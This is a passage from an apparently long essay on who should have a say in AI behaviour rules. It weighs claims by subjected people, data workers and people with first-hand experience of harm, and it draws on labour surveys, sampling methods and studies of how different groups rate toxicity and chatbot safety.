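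### Whether some people are more subject than others

The all-subjected principle is normally a pass-or-fail test. Andrić notes that a norm is either legally binding or it isn't, so it can't bind one person more than another. The principle therefore gives no obvious reason to give some of the people who pass more influence than others.

Sampling only the people whom the rules bind can greatly increase a group's share of the sample. Suppose that 5 per cent of a country's adults claim a benefit, and the government is choosing the rules for an AI system that will assess their claims. If the rules bind only claimants, all 1,000 people in the sample should be claimants. That is 20 times their share of the adult population, although each person's answer still counts once. If the rules bind every adult, because anyone might one day claim, a proportional sample would include only about 50 current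 claimants.

The idea of subjection doesn't settle which reading is right. Goodin and Arrhenius find that the principle comes closest to how states now allocate votes when it is read narrowly on where a law applies and broadly on what the law requires. That reading favours the sample of all adults. A government that wanted to learn how the system treats claimants would still have reason to oversample them and then apply population weights.

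Abizadeh's version leaves some room to go beyond equal numbers. He requires participation on terms consistent with everyone's freedom and equality, which he says rules out simple majority voting where a permanent majority can impose laws on a permanent minority without giving reasons. Suppose most claimants are pensioners and a few are disabled people of working age. The smaller group could lose every vote on how the system treats medical evidence. Abizadeh's condition would require the pensioners to give them reasons, and might justify extra places for disabled claimants in the discussion. He deliberately leaves open what political equality requires, so justifying extra votes for them would take a further argument.

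Another possibility is to treat subjection as a matter of degree. One possible measure is how much a person would lose by leaving. A worker who could find another job within a week is less in an employer's power than one whose visa depends on the job. Another measure is the number of decisions a system makes about a person. But suppose a worker must use an AI tool 200 times a day to format documents, while a claimant deals with the benefits system once a year and can't pay her rent if it makes a mistake. Counting decisions would give the worker far more influence than the claimant. Avoiding that result would require weighting each decision by how much it matters, which means measuring stakes. What a person would lose by leaving is also a kind of stake. Both measures therefore rely on the proportionality principle and share its problems.

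Subjection still matters in a way that the size of a loss doesn't capture. If a drought costs one farmer £5,000 and an official's order costs another farmer the same amount, only the second has had to obey someone. A developer could account for this in two steps, by giving a binding say only to people who must obey and then weighting their answers by how much they have at stake. Warren's view leads to a similar result in one step. He counts self-determination among people's essential interests, so living under rules without a say in them is already a serious effect. His approach has the advantage of including the job applicant, whom the two-step method would leave out.

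Subjection to a system is at least easier to verify than a stake in it. An employment contract or a letter from a benefits office can show that someone has to deal with the system, which makes it harder for impostors to join a survey. But the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know whom its customers compel to use it. The developer would have to recruit these people through employers and government agencies, which may not want anyone to ask their workers or claimants about the system.

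## The case for data workers

The people who follow an AI company's rules most closely are often contractors rather than its users or employees. A contractor who rates a chatbot's answers has to apply the developer's written guidelines, and may lose pay or future work if her ratings look wrong. Her ratings help to train the model. A random sample of the public would include very few people like her, if any. Unions and researchers who work with such contractors want AI companies to listen to these workers much more.

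### Who the workers are

Data workers include social media moderators, because companies train automatic filters on moderators' decisions. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes how technology companies in the global North outsource data work to poorer countries. Most of the workers find small tasks as independent contractors on platforms such as Appen and Microworkers.

Others work for outsourcing companies, often in an office. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) identifies 17 such firms. Ten of them operate in Africa, across 43 of its 55 countries, and their clients are mostly North American and European. Pidoux and colleagues know of no official count of Africa's data workers.

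They also wrote a questionnaire with the African Content Moderators Union, which sent it to its network. Of the 58 people who answered the question about pay, 34 earned between $251 and $500 a month, or roughly $1.50 to $3 an hour for a 40-hour week. The average in Kenya, where nearly all the respondents lived, is $590 a month. Only 81 people replied, and 67 of them were out of work, so the figures may not represent current workers.

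Pay is higher in the United States but still low by local standards. The technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 per cent received any pay when no tasks were available.

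Specialists can earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers that rate in October 2026. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor, which finds professionals for AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Rates vary widely even within a field. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed median advertised rates for law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. Advertised rates don't show how many hours workers get. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the specialists as a mix of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

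### Specialists and AI judges

A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), profiles one of these specialists, a writer who goes by Katya. Mercor hired her after AI had taken over much of her previous line of work. She and several hundred others wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours. Developers want such lists because advertising copy and financial analysis have no automatic test comparable to checking whether code runs.

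Developers also replace some human raters with AI models. Coyne reports that in early studies, models trained on AI rankings matched or beat those trained on human rankings on benchmarks, and the AI rankings cost much less. Once a doctor has written that a good answer must warn about drug interactions, for example, a model can check thousands of answers for that warning. The developer then needs fewer people to apply norms and depends more on the few who write them.

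A specialist like this sets a small norm of her own within her field, whereas an ordinary rater applies norms that someone else set, even though her choices make up the training data.

### Whose judgment the ratings carry

OpenAI's InstructGPT project is still the best-documented example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Coyne notes that OpenAI screened them for agreement with the researchers, using a soft cut-off of 75 per cent. The researchers then wrote detailed instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room.

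The small group of contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. If they shared the work evenly, each contractor ranked answers to about 825 prompts, while each participant in OpenAI's 2025 survey ranked answers to at most 20.

Yet much of what the contractors passed on was the researchers' judgment. The researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same person could rank the same answers differently at each stage. The contractors filled Coyne's extension role only in part. They agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time, so the instructions left plenty of room for their own tastes. A second group, who had not been screened, agreed slightly more often, at 77 per cent.

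Screening labellers for agreement with experts became common, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes how developers keep only those who agree closely. But Coyne also cites a 2022 Anthropic project in which raters decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

Outsiders can't easily tell which approach companies use now. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), part of a series that grades developers on what they publish, reports that in 2023 every company it assessed was opaque about data labour. In 2024 several companies said they used no human labour to create training data. Much of the recent information comes from workers, journalists and job adverts, and the workers may know little themselves. Katya's managers, for example, called the developer only "the client".

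### Payment for labour

One argument for giving data workers more influence is that they helped build the model. A 2019 industry estimate put data work at about 80 per cent of the hours that go into AI development. That estimate predates today's chatbots, but a modern model still depends on the judgments of thousands of people.

An obvious objection is that the company has already paid data workers for their work, and a carpenter who sells a chair at a fair price has no say in who sits on it. Many data workers would answer that they weren't paid fairly, and their unpaid waiting time alone suggests they are right. But they should then get more money, since extra votes on how a chatbot discusses abortion would not make up for low pay.

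A better reply is that paying someone for their time doesn't settle what the buyer may do with the result. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 52 per cent of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 per cent thought it would replace their own. Workers deciding whether to take such a job have good reason to ask who the client is and what the data is for.

Workers can have this kind of control. DiSalvo, Rothschild and colleagues (2024), in *When Workers Want to Say No*, describe DataWorks, a small data-services firm they run inside a US university. Its staff wrote an agreement setting out what one client could and couldn't do with their labels, and the client signed it.

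Raters' labour supports giving them a say over how the data is used, but not a larger say over what a chatbot tells the public. Engineers and electricians also helped to build the model, as did everyone whose writing it was trained on. If influence followed contribution, raters would have to share it with all of them, and a person who had only suffered from the model's mistakes would get none.

### Guidelines and penalties

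Raters also have a claim under the all-subjected principle, because they must obey their guidelines. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, show how raters are bound in this way on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Between November 2022 and January 2023, they and a class of graduate students interviewed 52 "requesters", the people who post tasks. All were in the US, and 38 were doing research rather than building commercial products, so their practices may differ from those of a large AI company.

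Most requesters had only a vague idea of who did their work. Many assumed it was "the general public", although they filtered out workers in ways that made this unlikely. Several accepted only people with an approval rating of at least 95, 98 or 99 per cent on earlier tasks, and one looked for native English speakers. Some requesters compared workers' answers with their own, or with the majority's, and rejected the ones that differed. They worried a great deal about "bad actors" who clicked at random for money, but this check can't distinguish a careless worker from one who sincerely disagrees.

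Suppose that one rater in ten finds a certain kind of joke offensive. A requester has three people judge each joke and rejects any answer that differs from the majority. The other two raters will outvote an offended rater 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If such jokes make up more than about 6 per cent of her tasks, her approval rating will fall below 95 per cent even if all her other answers are accepted, and some requesters will stop offering her work. She therefore has a strong incentive to guess what the others will say.

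A data worker has to follow the guidelines, so she has a claim to a say over what they require of her. She could reasonably ask for clearer wording, permission to answer "unsure", a way to appeal when her work is rejected, and longer time limits. In the US survey, more than half of the workers who had a target time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

It is harder to argue from this that raters should have a say over the chatbot. Tax inspectors must follow instructions about tax law, but people don't generally conclude that they should have extra votes on tax. Similarly, a rater may have to mark one-sided political answers as bad, but the norm behind that instruction governs the model and affects its users. The tax comparison can miss that a rater who finds an instruction degrading, for example because it makes her approve insults to her own religion, has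 to act against her conscience all day. That supports a right to refuse the task without penalty, which protects her better than one vote among thousands.

### Disturbing material

Developers building filters for violent or sexual material have usually needed people to look at a lot of it. According to a Time investigation that Pidoux and colleagues cite, workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour to read and classify disturbing content for ChatGPT's systems. In the union's questionnaire, 63 people answered the question about problems at work, of whom 54 reported high emotional stress and 47 reported a lack of psychological support. The union recruited respondents through its own network, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. In the US survey, only 23 per cent of workers had health insurance from their employer.

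Under the proportionality principle, moderators' claim to overrepresentation depends on what they have at stake. They have a stake in how much graphic material they must view, whether they see it blurred or in full, and when they may stop. They also have a less obvious stake in the behaviour norms, because a complicated rule takes more examples to teach than a simple one, and moderators have to view those examples.

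Suppose a filter needs 5,000 labelled examples for each category of violent image, and three people judge every example. A rule with two categories, allowed and forbidden, requires 30,000 viewings. A rule with six categories, which treats war photography, medical images and horror films differently, requires 90,000. One manager told Pidoux and colleagues about a quota of 50 tasks a day. At that rate, the six-category rule would take 1,800 working days of looking at violent images, compared with 600 for the two-category rule.

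This doesn't mean that moderators should decide the rule alone. A crude filter can block the work of historians and doctors, and a poor one may expose users to more gore. But a company that consulted only its users would overlook the serious burden that the more complicated rule places on moderators. A company could also look for ways to reduce that burden, such as having an AI model label the easy cases.

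Exposure to distressing material does not justify a larger say over political neutrality, because reading something like a summary of two parties' tax plans is not distressing. It also does not justify a larger say for most specialists. A lawyer who writes criteria for contract reviews has no stronger claim on this ground than any other user.

### Where the rules fail

Someone who applies a rule to hundreds of cases will notice problems that its author didn't foresee. Pidoux and colleagues report that moderators in Africa work from guidelines written for English-speaking Western countries, which don't fit local politics or languages. At DataWorks, a client asked the staff, who were all Black Americans, to mark which phrases were African American English. The workers pointed out that there is more than one such dialect, and that they knew only the Southern version.

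This makes data workers a valuable source of evidence, whether or not anyone owes them a say. They know about norms that they have applied many times and that require difficult distinctions, such as telling a threat from a joke. They know less about what happens after the chatbot answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors couldn't see the context of a customer's prompt, so a contractor might not know whether a question about poisons came from a novelist or a teenager.

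Experience also doesn't guarantee skill. In the US survey, 87 per cent of workers said they regularly got tasks they had too little training for. A company could test how much its raters know by asking them which guidelines are unclear, then checking whether those guidelines produce more disagreement and complaints from users. If experienced raters predicted the problems better than new ones, the company would have good reason to oversample them. It would not need to give them influence weights, because a correct warning is useful even if few people give it.

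### Authority over everyone else

Even a rater with a strong claim against her employer has no obvious right to decide what other people's chatbots say, and forty unelected contractors shouldn't set the rules for hundreds of millions of users. Coyne finds it implausible that any of the usual sources of authority, such as consent, fairness and democratic representation, gives annotators authority just for being annotators.

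Defenders can answer that raters already have this influence, and that the only question is whether they exercise it openly. This is partly true, since InstructGPT's instructions left raters a lot of room for judgment. But it supports recruiting a more representative group of raters at least as well as it supports giving the existing ones more power.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority, developers may want to give more weight to labellers who belong to it. But that extra weight is based on membership of the minority, so it would apply equally to a member who had never labelled anything.

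Data workers also disagree among themselves. When the DataWorks staff asked the client to put a Black researcher in charge of the dialect project, a newer colleague found the idea insulting because it implied that they objected to the researcher's race rather than to the data. In the US survey, 74 per cent of workers worried that AI would spread disinformation, but only 47 per cent worried that it would help to suppress free speech. A Kenyan moderator on a three-month contract and an American lawyer on $400 an hour may have little in common beyond being called data workers. A company that wants to know what data workers think should therefore sample separately by country and type of task, rather than rely on a few spokespeople.

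None of this shows whether data workers, as a group, want different things from a chatbot than other people do. The surveys in Africa and the United States mostly covered pay, working conditions and fears. If data workers' views on political neutrality match the public's, oversampling them on that topic would change very little.

### Democracy at work

Some of the best arguments for giving data workers a say apply to workers in any industry. A manager can give orders and punish disobedience with dismissal, much as a government can with fines and prison, so people who think subjects should help choose their government have a reason to think the same about firms. The common reply that workers can leave is less convincing when 86 per cent of the US respondents worry about paying their bills, or when a migrant moderator in Nairobi depends on her employer for a visa. Gould's account, which bases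 equal rights on membership of a shared activity, leads to the same conclusion. A more practical argument is that people who do a job usually know how to improve it.

DiSalvo and colleagues treat workplace democracy as workers' ability to meaningfully influence their tasks and surroundings. The dialect project tested that ability. Workers asked for the removal of phrases that were sexual, homophobic or racist. They then began to ask who would want a tool that could identify Black speakers, and stopped work until the client explained. DataWorks kept paying them. The client added a profanity filter, a space for comments, and an option to mark a phrase as "concerning" rather than correct or incorrect. Months later, a second batch still contained offensive phrases, so the workers stopped again. They finished the job only after the client had cleaned the data and signed their agreement.

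DiSalvo and colleagues admit that such an agreement is nearly impossible to enforce. The university also subsidises DataWorks, and this client wanted to behave ethically. A worker on an ordinary platform who stopped to ask questions would probably lose the task to someone else.

Outsourcing is a further problem, because Chan's argument for reserving equal power for a company's employees would leave out most raters, who have a contract with a supplier or a platform. If the contract decides who belongs, a company can reduce the number of people with a say by outsourcing their work. Even the workers find it confusing who they work for. When Pidoux and colleagues asked people which companies they had worked for, 15 of 68 named Facebook or its owner, Meta, and 11 of those 15 also named an outsourcing firm.

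A better question is who controls the work. A moderator who spends two years on one client's guidelines, under targets that serve the client, has a good claim to count as a member of the client's firm when it revises those guidelines. Katya's first project shut down within days of her joining, so it would be odd to call her a member of that client's firm. Her claim is mainly against Mercor, which decides whether she gets another project and what software monitors her work.

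Membership still wouldn't give raters priority over the public. If every engineer, accountant and rater at an AI company had an equal vote, the company would treat its workers better, but it would still be making rules for people outside it.

### Finding people who are afraid to answer

No public list of data workers exists, and many are afraid to talk. In the union questionnaire, 52 of 63 people said they feared reprisals for speaking up, and 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements. An open advert would attract impostors, so researchers have relied on workers' own organisations. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) draws on a five-minute survey sent to a messaging channel run by a Kenyan workers' collective. This method reaches genuine workers cheaply, but only those who already belong to an organisation.

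The Data Workers' Inquiry favoured depth over a large sample. In *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, Miceli, Dinika and colleagues (2025) explain how they recruited 25 data workers in ten countries between 2023 and 2025, mostly through people they already knew. Each worker spent 50 to 70 hours investigating their own workplace, was paid €35 an hour, and chose how to present the results. The 21 works include podcasts, comics and an animated film. Every recruit had to have some experience of organising colleagues, partly because organisers know how to handle the risks. The project is therefore a poor guide to how many workers hold a given view, but it is useful for learning what it takes to let them speak.

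Three moderators of Facebook and Instagram posts in Germany wanted to name their employer, Telus Digital, in a podcast despite strict confidentiality agreements. They used pseudonyms, distorted their voices, and spoke German so that nobody would recognise their accents in English. Lawyers checked the podcast before its release. In Kenya, a former moderator who interviewed migrant women about sexual violence found the work so distressing that the organisers hired a trauma therapist.

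Researchers who want to estimate what percentage of data workers hold a view could use respondent-driven sampling, a method for groups that have no list of members. They start with a few workers, give each some invitations to pass on, and ask every participant how many other data workers they know. A person who knows 40 others is about eight times as likely to receive an invitation as a person who knows five. To correct for this, researchers weight each person's answers by one divided by the number of other data workers that person knows.

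Suppose that 100 people reply. Eighty are union activists who know 40 colleagues each, and 20 are home workers who know five each. If 90 per cent of the activists and 40 per cent of the home workers want a right to refuse graphic material, the raw result is 80 per cent in favour. Weighting each reply by the inverse of the number of colleagues known lowers this to 57 per cent. By Kish's approximation, the 100 weighted replies are only about as precise as 42 unweighted ones. Weighting also can't bring in workers who know no colleagues.

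An AI company could do better, because its suppliers know whom they pay. It could require every supplier to give its payroll for the past year to an independent research organisation, which would draw a random sample and keep the names secret. The AI company and the supplier would both release workers from their confidentiality agreements, and workers would answer on paid time. Suppliers might leave out people they considered troublesome, so the researchers could check the payrolls against a union's list of members who had agreed to help. If only 120 of 200 members appeared on the payrolls, that would suggest suppliers had left people out.

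A coin toss can protect workers who don't trust these promises. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't show whether that person's true answer is yes. If 70 per cent of people say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 20 come from the half who told the truth, so the real figure is about 40 per cent. With 400 people, the margin of error is about ±9 points, compared with ±5 for a direct question.

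### Unions, works councils and a right to contest

A survey, however careful, leaves the decision with the company. Other arrangements give workers more power over a narrower range of questions.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampled survey | A random selection of workers | Anything the developer will consider | The developer can ignore it |
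| Union | Members | Pay, hours, exposure, dismissals | Scattered contractors are hard to organise |
| Works council | Elected staff of one employer | Conditions at that employer | The client, not the employer, writes the guidelines |
| Right to contest | Anyone who applies a guideline | The guideline in question | Workers may fear retaliation |

The moderators at Telus Digital had a works council and belonged to ver.di, a large German union. Miceli and colleagues report that ver.di gave them no legal protection for the podcast, and the moderators complained about this in the recording. On pay and exposure to harmful content, unions still have an advantage over a survey, because their members can refuse to work. But unions have much less reason to bargain over how a chatbot describes an election.

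Governments can also set minimum standards. The International Labour Organization adopted a treaty on platform work in June 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). ITF's *Historic victory for platform workers* calls it the world's first. The treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and it may do more for people who find tasks on platforms than for moderators who work in an outsourcing firm's office.

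A right to contest guidelines would let raters use what they know best. Rothschild and colleagues recommend that requesters publish their criteria for accepting or rejecting work, involve workers' representatives in designing those criteria, and let workers appeal. They also recommend regular audits by an independent body. An AI company could add a button like the "concerning" option at DataWorks. A rater who pressed it would explain what was wrong with the guideline, and would still receive her normal pay for the task and keep her approval rating.

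The company would have to answer objections, or raters would soon stop objecting. If 1,000 raters each judged 50 answers a day and objected to one in 200, the company would receive 250 objections a day. It could group them by guideline, reply once to each group, and publish the guidelines that received the most objections, along with its reasons for keeping or changing them.

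## The case for people with first-hand knowledge of a harm

Data workers learn where a rule fails by applying it, while other people learn because the failure hurts them. A phrase that looks innocent to most people may be a familiar insult to the group it targets, and one that looks offensive may be harmless among friends. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, cite research in which an automatic filter was more likely to mark harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists.

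People who know a harm first-hand may therefore deserve a larger place in a sample, even if they have no special claim to power. They fill Coyne's evidence role. Coyne adds that when a judgment requires special knowledge, developers may leave out people who lack it.

Finding a problem takes far fewer people than measuring an opinion. Suppose that 40 per cent of a targeted group would recognise a coded insult in a chatbot's answer, and that 2 per cent of other people would. If 20 people from outside the group read the answer, the chance that at least one of them notices the insult is about 33 per cent. If five of the 20 belong to the group, the chance rises to 94 per cent. But on average only two or three of the 20 would object, so a company that went by majority vote would still approve the answer. To catch such problems, a company has to investigate each objection.

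### What a social position can teach

Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed from the 1970s, holds that people with little power often learn things about society that more powerful people have no need to notice. For example, a wheelchair user finds out which "accessible" entrances are locked in the evening, which someone who can walk in at the front has no reason to check.

A social position gives people access to evidence, but they still have to notice it, compare it with what others have seen, and work out what it means. Alison Wylie, a philosopher who defends the theory, rejects the idea that members of a group share one outlook or automatically know better.

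Activists have usually done more of this work than most people. Goyal and colleagues describe a study in which amateur raters were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to wrongly label content as racist or sexist. But people who understand one injustice well can overlook another. Goyal and colleagues also cite a filter trained on experts' labels that marked tweets associated with Black Americans as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets associated with white Americans.

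People with first-hand knowledge of a harm also have a moral claim to be heard. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "epistemic injustice" to wrong someone as a knower, for example by disbelieving her because of her accent. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI models risk a similar injustice when they misrepresent the views of minorities. The claim to a fair hearing is weaker than a claim to decide.

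Critics object that sampling by group treats the members of a group as interchangeable. A company that recruits ten Black participants to learn about racism may get ten people with very different experiences, and then report their answers as the view of Black people. The objection is more serious the more the members of a group disagree, which researchers can measure.

### Who marks a comment as toxic

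Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people in the United States to each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They estimated how much each trait changed the odds that someone would call a random comment toxic, holding the other traits constant. The last column of the table converts their results by assuming that a person without the trait would call 20 comments in 100 toxic.

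| Trait | Odds multiplied by | Comments called toxic, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important (against not important) | 1.84 | 32 |
| LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 29 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | 1.48 | 27 |
| Parent | 1.33 | 25 |
| Ethnic or racial minority | 1.13 | 22 |
| Has seen others targeted | 0.78 | 16 |

Personal experience of harassment therefore predicted a person's ratings better than belonging to an ethnic minority. But participants reported that experience after rating the comments, so the comments may have influenced what they remembered or counted as harassment.

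A stricter rating is also not necessarily better informed. Religion had the largest effect in the table, but religious people are unlikely to understand insults on 4chan better than everyone else. They may just have a lower threshold for calling something toxic. The comments were also chosen at random, so most raters judged few comments about their own group.

For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) showed 641 Americans 15 posts, five of them anti-Black. Black participants rated these five 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants 3.59. The gap is 0.30 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one about 58 per cent of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts.

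Participants' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their race did. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about denying racial inequality or resenting minorities tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, which accounts for about 26 per cent of the variation in ratings. In a sample with equal numbers of Black and white people, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations between the two groups would account for about 2 per cent. In a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, the link with racist beliefs was weaker but still significant, and race had no significant link with ratings of anti-Black posts.

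People who deny racism exists naturally see less of it in a post, so a company that selected raters by their answers to such a questionnaire would largely be choosing its results in advance. Selecting raters by race avoids this, but going by these figures, it would change the average rating only slightly.

Goyal and colleagues had separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and raters who were neither judge the same comments, many of which mentioned the two groups. Raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to their ratings, though such a difference can be small. The third pool excluded both groups, so the comparison probably exaggerates how far either group differs from a random sample of the public.

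### Differences within groups

The most detailed data on chatbots come from Google's *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For one part of the dataset, the team recruited 123 Americans, roughly balanced by race and age, and later removed 19 for careless work. The other 104 each rated all 350 conversations, whereas most rating projects use three to five people per item. Aroyo and colleagues use race, age and gender as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly.

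In one conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when they got back. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters (70 per cent) called the exchange unsafe, compared with nine of the 25 white raters (36 per cent). Even so, race accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in their answers.

A difference of that size can still reverse a decision. If a company asked five people like the white raters and went by the majority, it would label the answer unsafe about 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 84 per cent if it asked five people like the Black raters. But the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and such large gaps are probably not typical.

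*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed the whole dataset of 252 raters in the US and India and 1,340 conversations, and estimated how widely raters vary in strictness. Accounting for race, gender, age and education, and for how race combines with the other three, reduced that spread by only about 4 per cent. (The comparison is rough, because 44 raters didn't give their race and may be missing from the adjusted estimate.) Most of the differences in strictness were therefore between demographically similar raters.

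Race alone made no clear difference, but race combined with gender sometimes did. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. A quota for "Asian" raters would mix the two groups, and their differences would partly cancel out.

Finer categories can contain very few people. The dataset has ten Indigenous raters, a category that includes Native Hawaiians, Alaska Natives and Indigenous Mexicans. Homan and colleagues highlight that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education had about three times the odds of calling a conversation unsafe, compared with white raters. But the plausible range runs from 0.8 to 15.7 times, so there may be no difference.

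Google's safety specialists disagreed with the majority of raters on 34 per cent of the 350 conversations, and in nearly all of these cases the specialist chose "unsafe". A majority vote can hide a minority of raters who noticed the same problem, so this doesn't show that the specialists knew more than the people at risk.

Kumar and colleagues found another sign that individuals differ more than groups do. Adjusting a toxicity filter's threshold improved its accuracy by 22 per cent when they tailored it to each demographic group, and by 86 per cent when they tailored it to each person.

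### Recruiting by experience

Large differences within groups weaken the case for demographic quotas, because a quota selects people by category, whether or not they have experienced the harm. Suppose that 40 per cent of a group have suffered a certain kind of harassment, compared with 10 per cent of other people. A company that recruits 100 members of the group will get about 40 who have experienced it. If the company instead asks candidates about the harassment directly, it can recruit 100 people who have experienced it, and some will come from outside the group.

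Impostors can also learn from a direct question what to claim, so the company could ask for an account of what happened before it says whom it is looking for. Demographic quotas are still useful when nobody knows which experiences matter, because they keep a company from accidentally missing a whole group.

Gowaikar and colleagues propose measuring how badly a model fits each person, rather than each group's average. In one of their datasets, 22 people chosen for their diversity compared pictures of public spaces in Montreal, and some scored them in clearly different patterns. This approach doesn't assume that people of the same age or ethnicity agree, but 22 people are too few to show how common any pattern is.

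Local knowledge is another kind of experience. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, cite a finding that people who live outside a region are more likely to accept a stereotyped picture of it as representative. To test health chatbots in India, they consulted five civil-society organisations, then paid 15 speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam to write questions from their own lives and judge the answers. These judges were more sensitive than AI judges to nuances of language and fact, which is a reason not to leave the judging to models.

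Yet 14 of the 15 had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. Many such organisations work with rural and low-income people, whose health problems and ways of asking about them may be quite different. Someone can speak the same language as these people without knowing first-hand what it is like to live far from a clinic.

### Chatbot rules from four communities

Ratings show that someone objects to a chatbot's answer, but not what the chatbot should have done instead. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind asked 44 people from four US groups to discuss this: women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. The team paid participants $75 an hour and held two 90-minute online sessions for each group, with different people in each session.

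Specialists in online hate first listed ways people insult each group. The researchers used this list to make one chatbot provoke another, and picked six to ten ambiguous conversations for each session. Participants rated the conversations alone, discussed them with a moderator, and rated them again. Two researchers then turned the participants' comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the wording was faithful.

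Some comments drew on knowledge that an outsider might lack. In one conversation, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in the industry had made him ineligible for a scholarship. A participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't judge and referred him to someone who could. Another chatbot attributed the shortage of African Americans in technology to their lack of computers and internet access. A participant said this was partly correct but ignored the poorer services that states provide to Black schools.

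Bergman and colleagues sorted the rules into categories and compared them with the rules for the chatbots Claude, Sparrow (an experimental DeepMind system) and Meta's Llama 2. The Claude rules are from 2023, not from the 2026 constitution. The table shows the percentage of rules in each set that fall into each main category. A rule can count in more than one category.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
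|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Helpful | 19 | 5 | 17 | 7 |
| Humble about what it knows | 13 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Considerate | 13 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Factual | 11 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Harmless | 11 | 31 | 38 | 73 |
| Honest about itself | 11 | 16 | 21 | 0 |
| Respects rights | 0 | 11 | 0 | 13 |

The participants' rules put less emphasis on avoiding harm than the developers' rules did, and more on fairness between groups, useful context and admitting uncertainty. All four communities wanted accurate answers with sources. Some requests came from only one community. For example, Latino participants objected to the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants didn't want a chatbot to infer race from skin colour.

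Bergman and colleagues suggest that people who are often disbelieved may care more about impartiality and humility. Their study can't test this because it had no comparison group from outside the four communities. Other people might have asked for much the same things. Truthfulness was also the most common request among PRISM's participants, who weren't recruited for their experience of marginalisation.

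The choice of conversations probably shaped the rules too. *CALMA* (2025), a later proposal for finding the values that matter to a community, notes that STELA used dialogues that researchers had curated on themes set in advance. Participants reading about ethnic stereotypes have little reason to bring up privacy or weapons. The researchers also left out the most toxic examples, which may be one reason so few of the rules concern harmlessness.

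Counting rules doesn't show which ones matter most, and 38 rules from 44 people, who didn't have to agree on the final list, can't show how common any view is. Bergman and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether rules from affected communities prevent more harm than developers' rules. A company could test this by training one copy of a model on each set of rules, then asking people from those communities to report harmful answers from both copies without knowing which was which.

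Protecting participants can also hide the harm a study is meant to find. Goyal and colleagues, for example, let no more than 30 per cent of the comments their raters saw be ones that a filter had scored as likely to be toxic. A company could instead ask people to describe past incidents in as much detail as they choose, which would spare them from reading new insults.

### How many people in the room

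The number of people from a particular group can affect what each of them feels able to say in a discussion, but not in a survey, where each person answers alone. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter argued in 1977 that when a minority makes up less than about 15 per cent of a group, its members stand out as representatives of that minority, which puts pressure on how they behave. Researchers use the term "critical mass" for the number at which this pressure eases.

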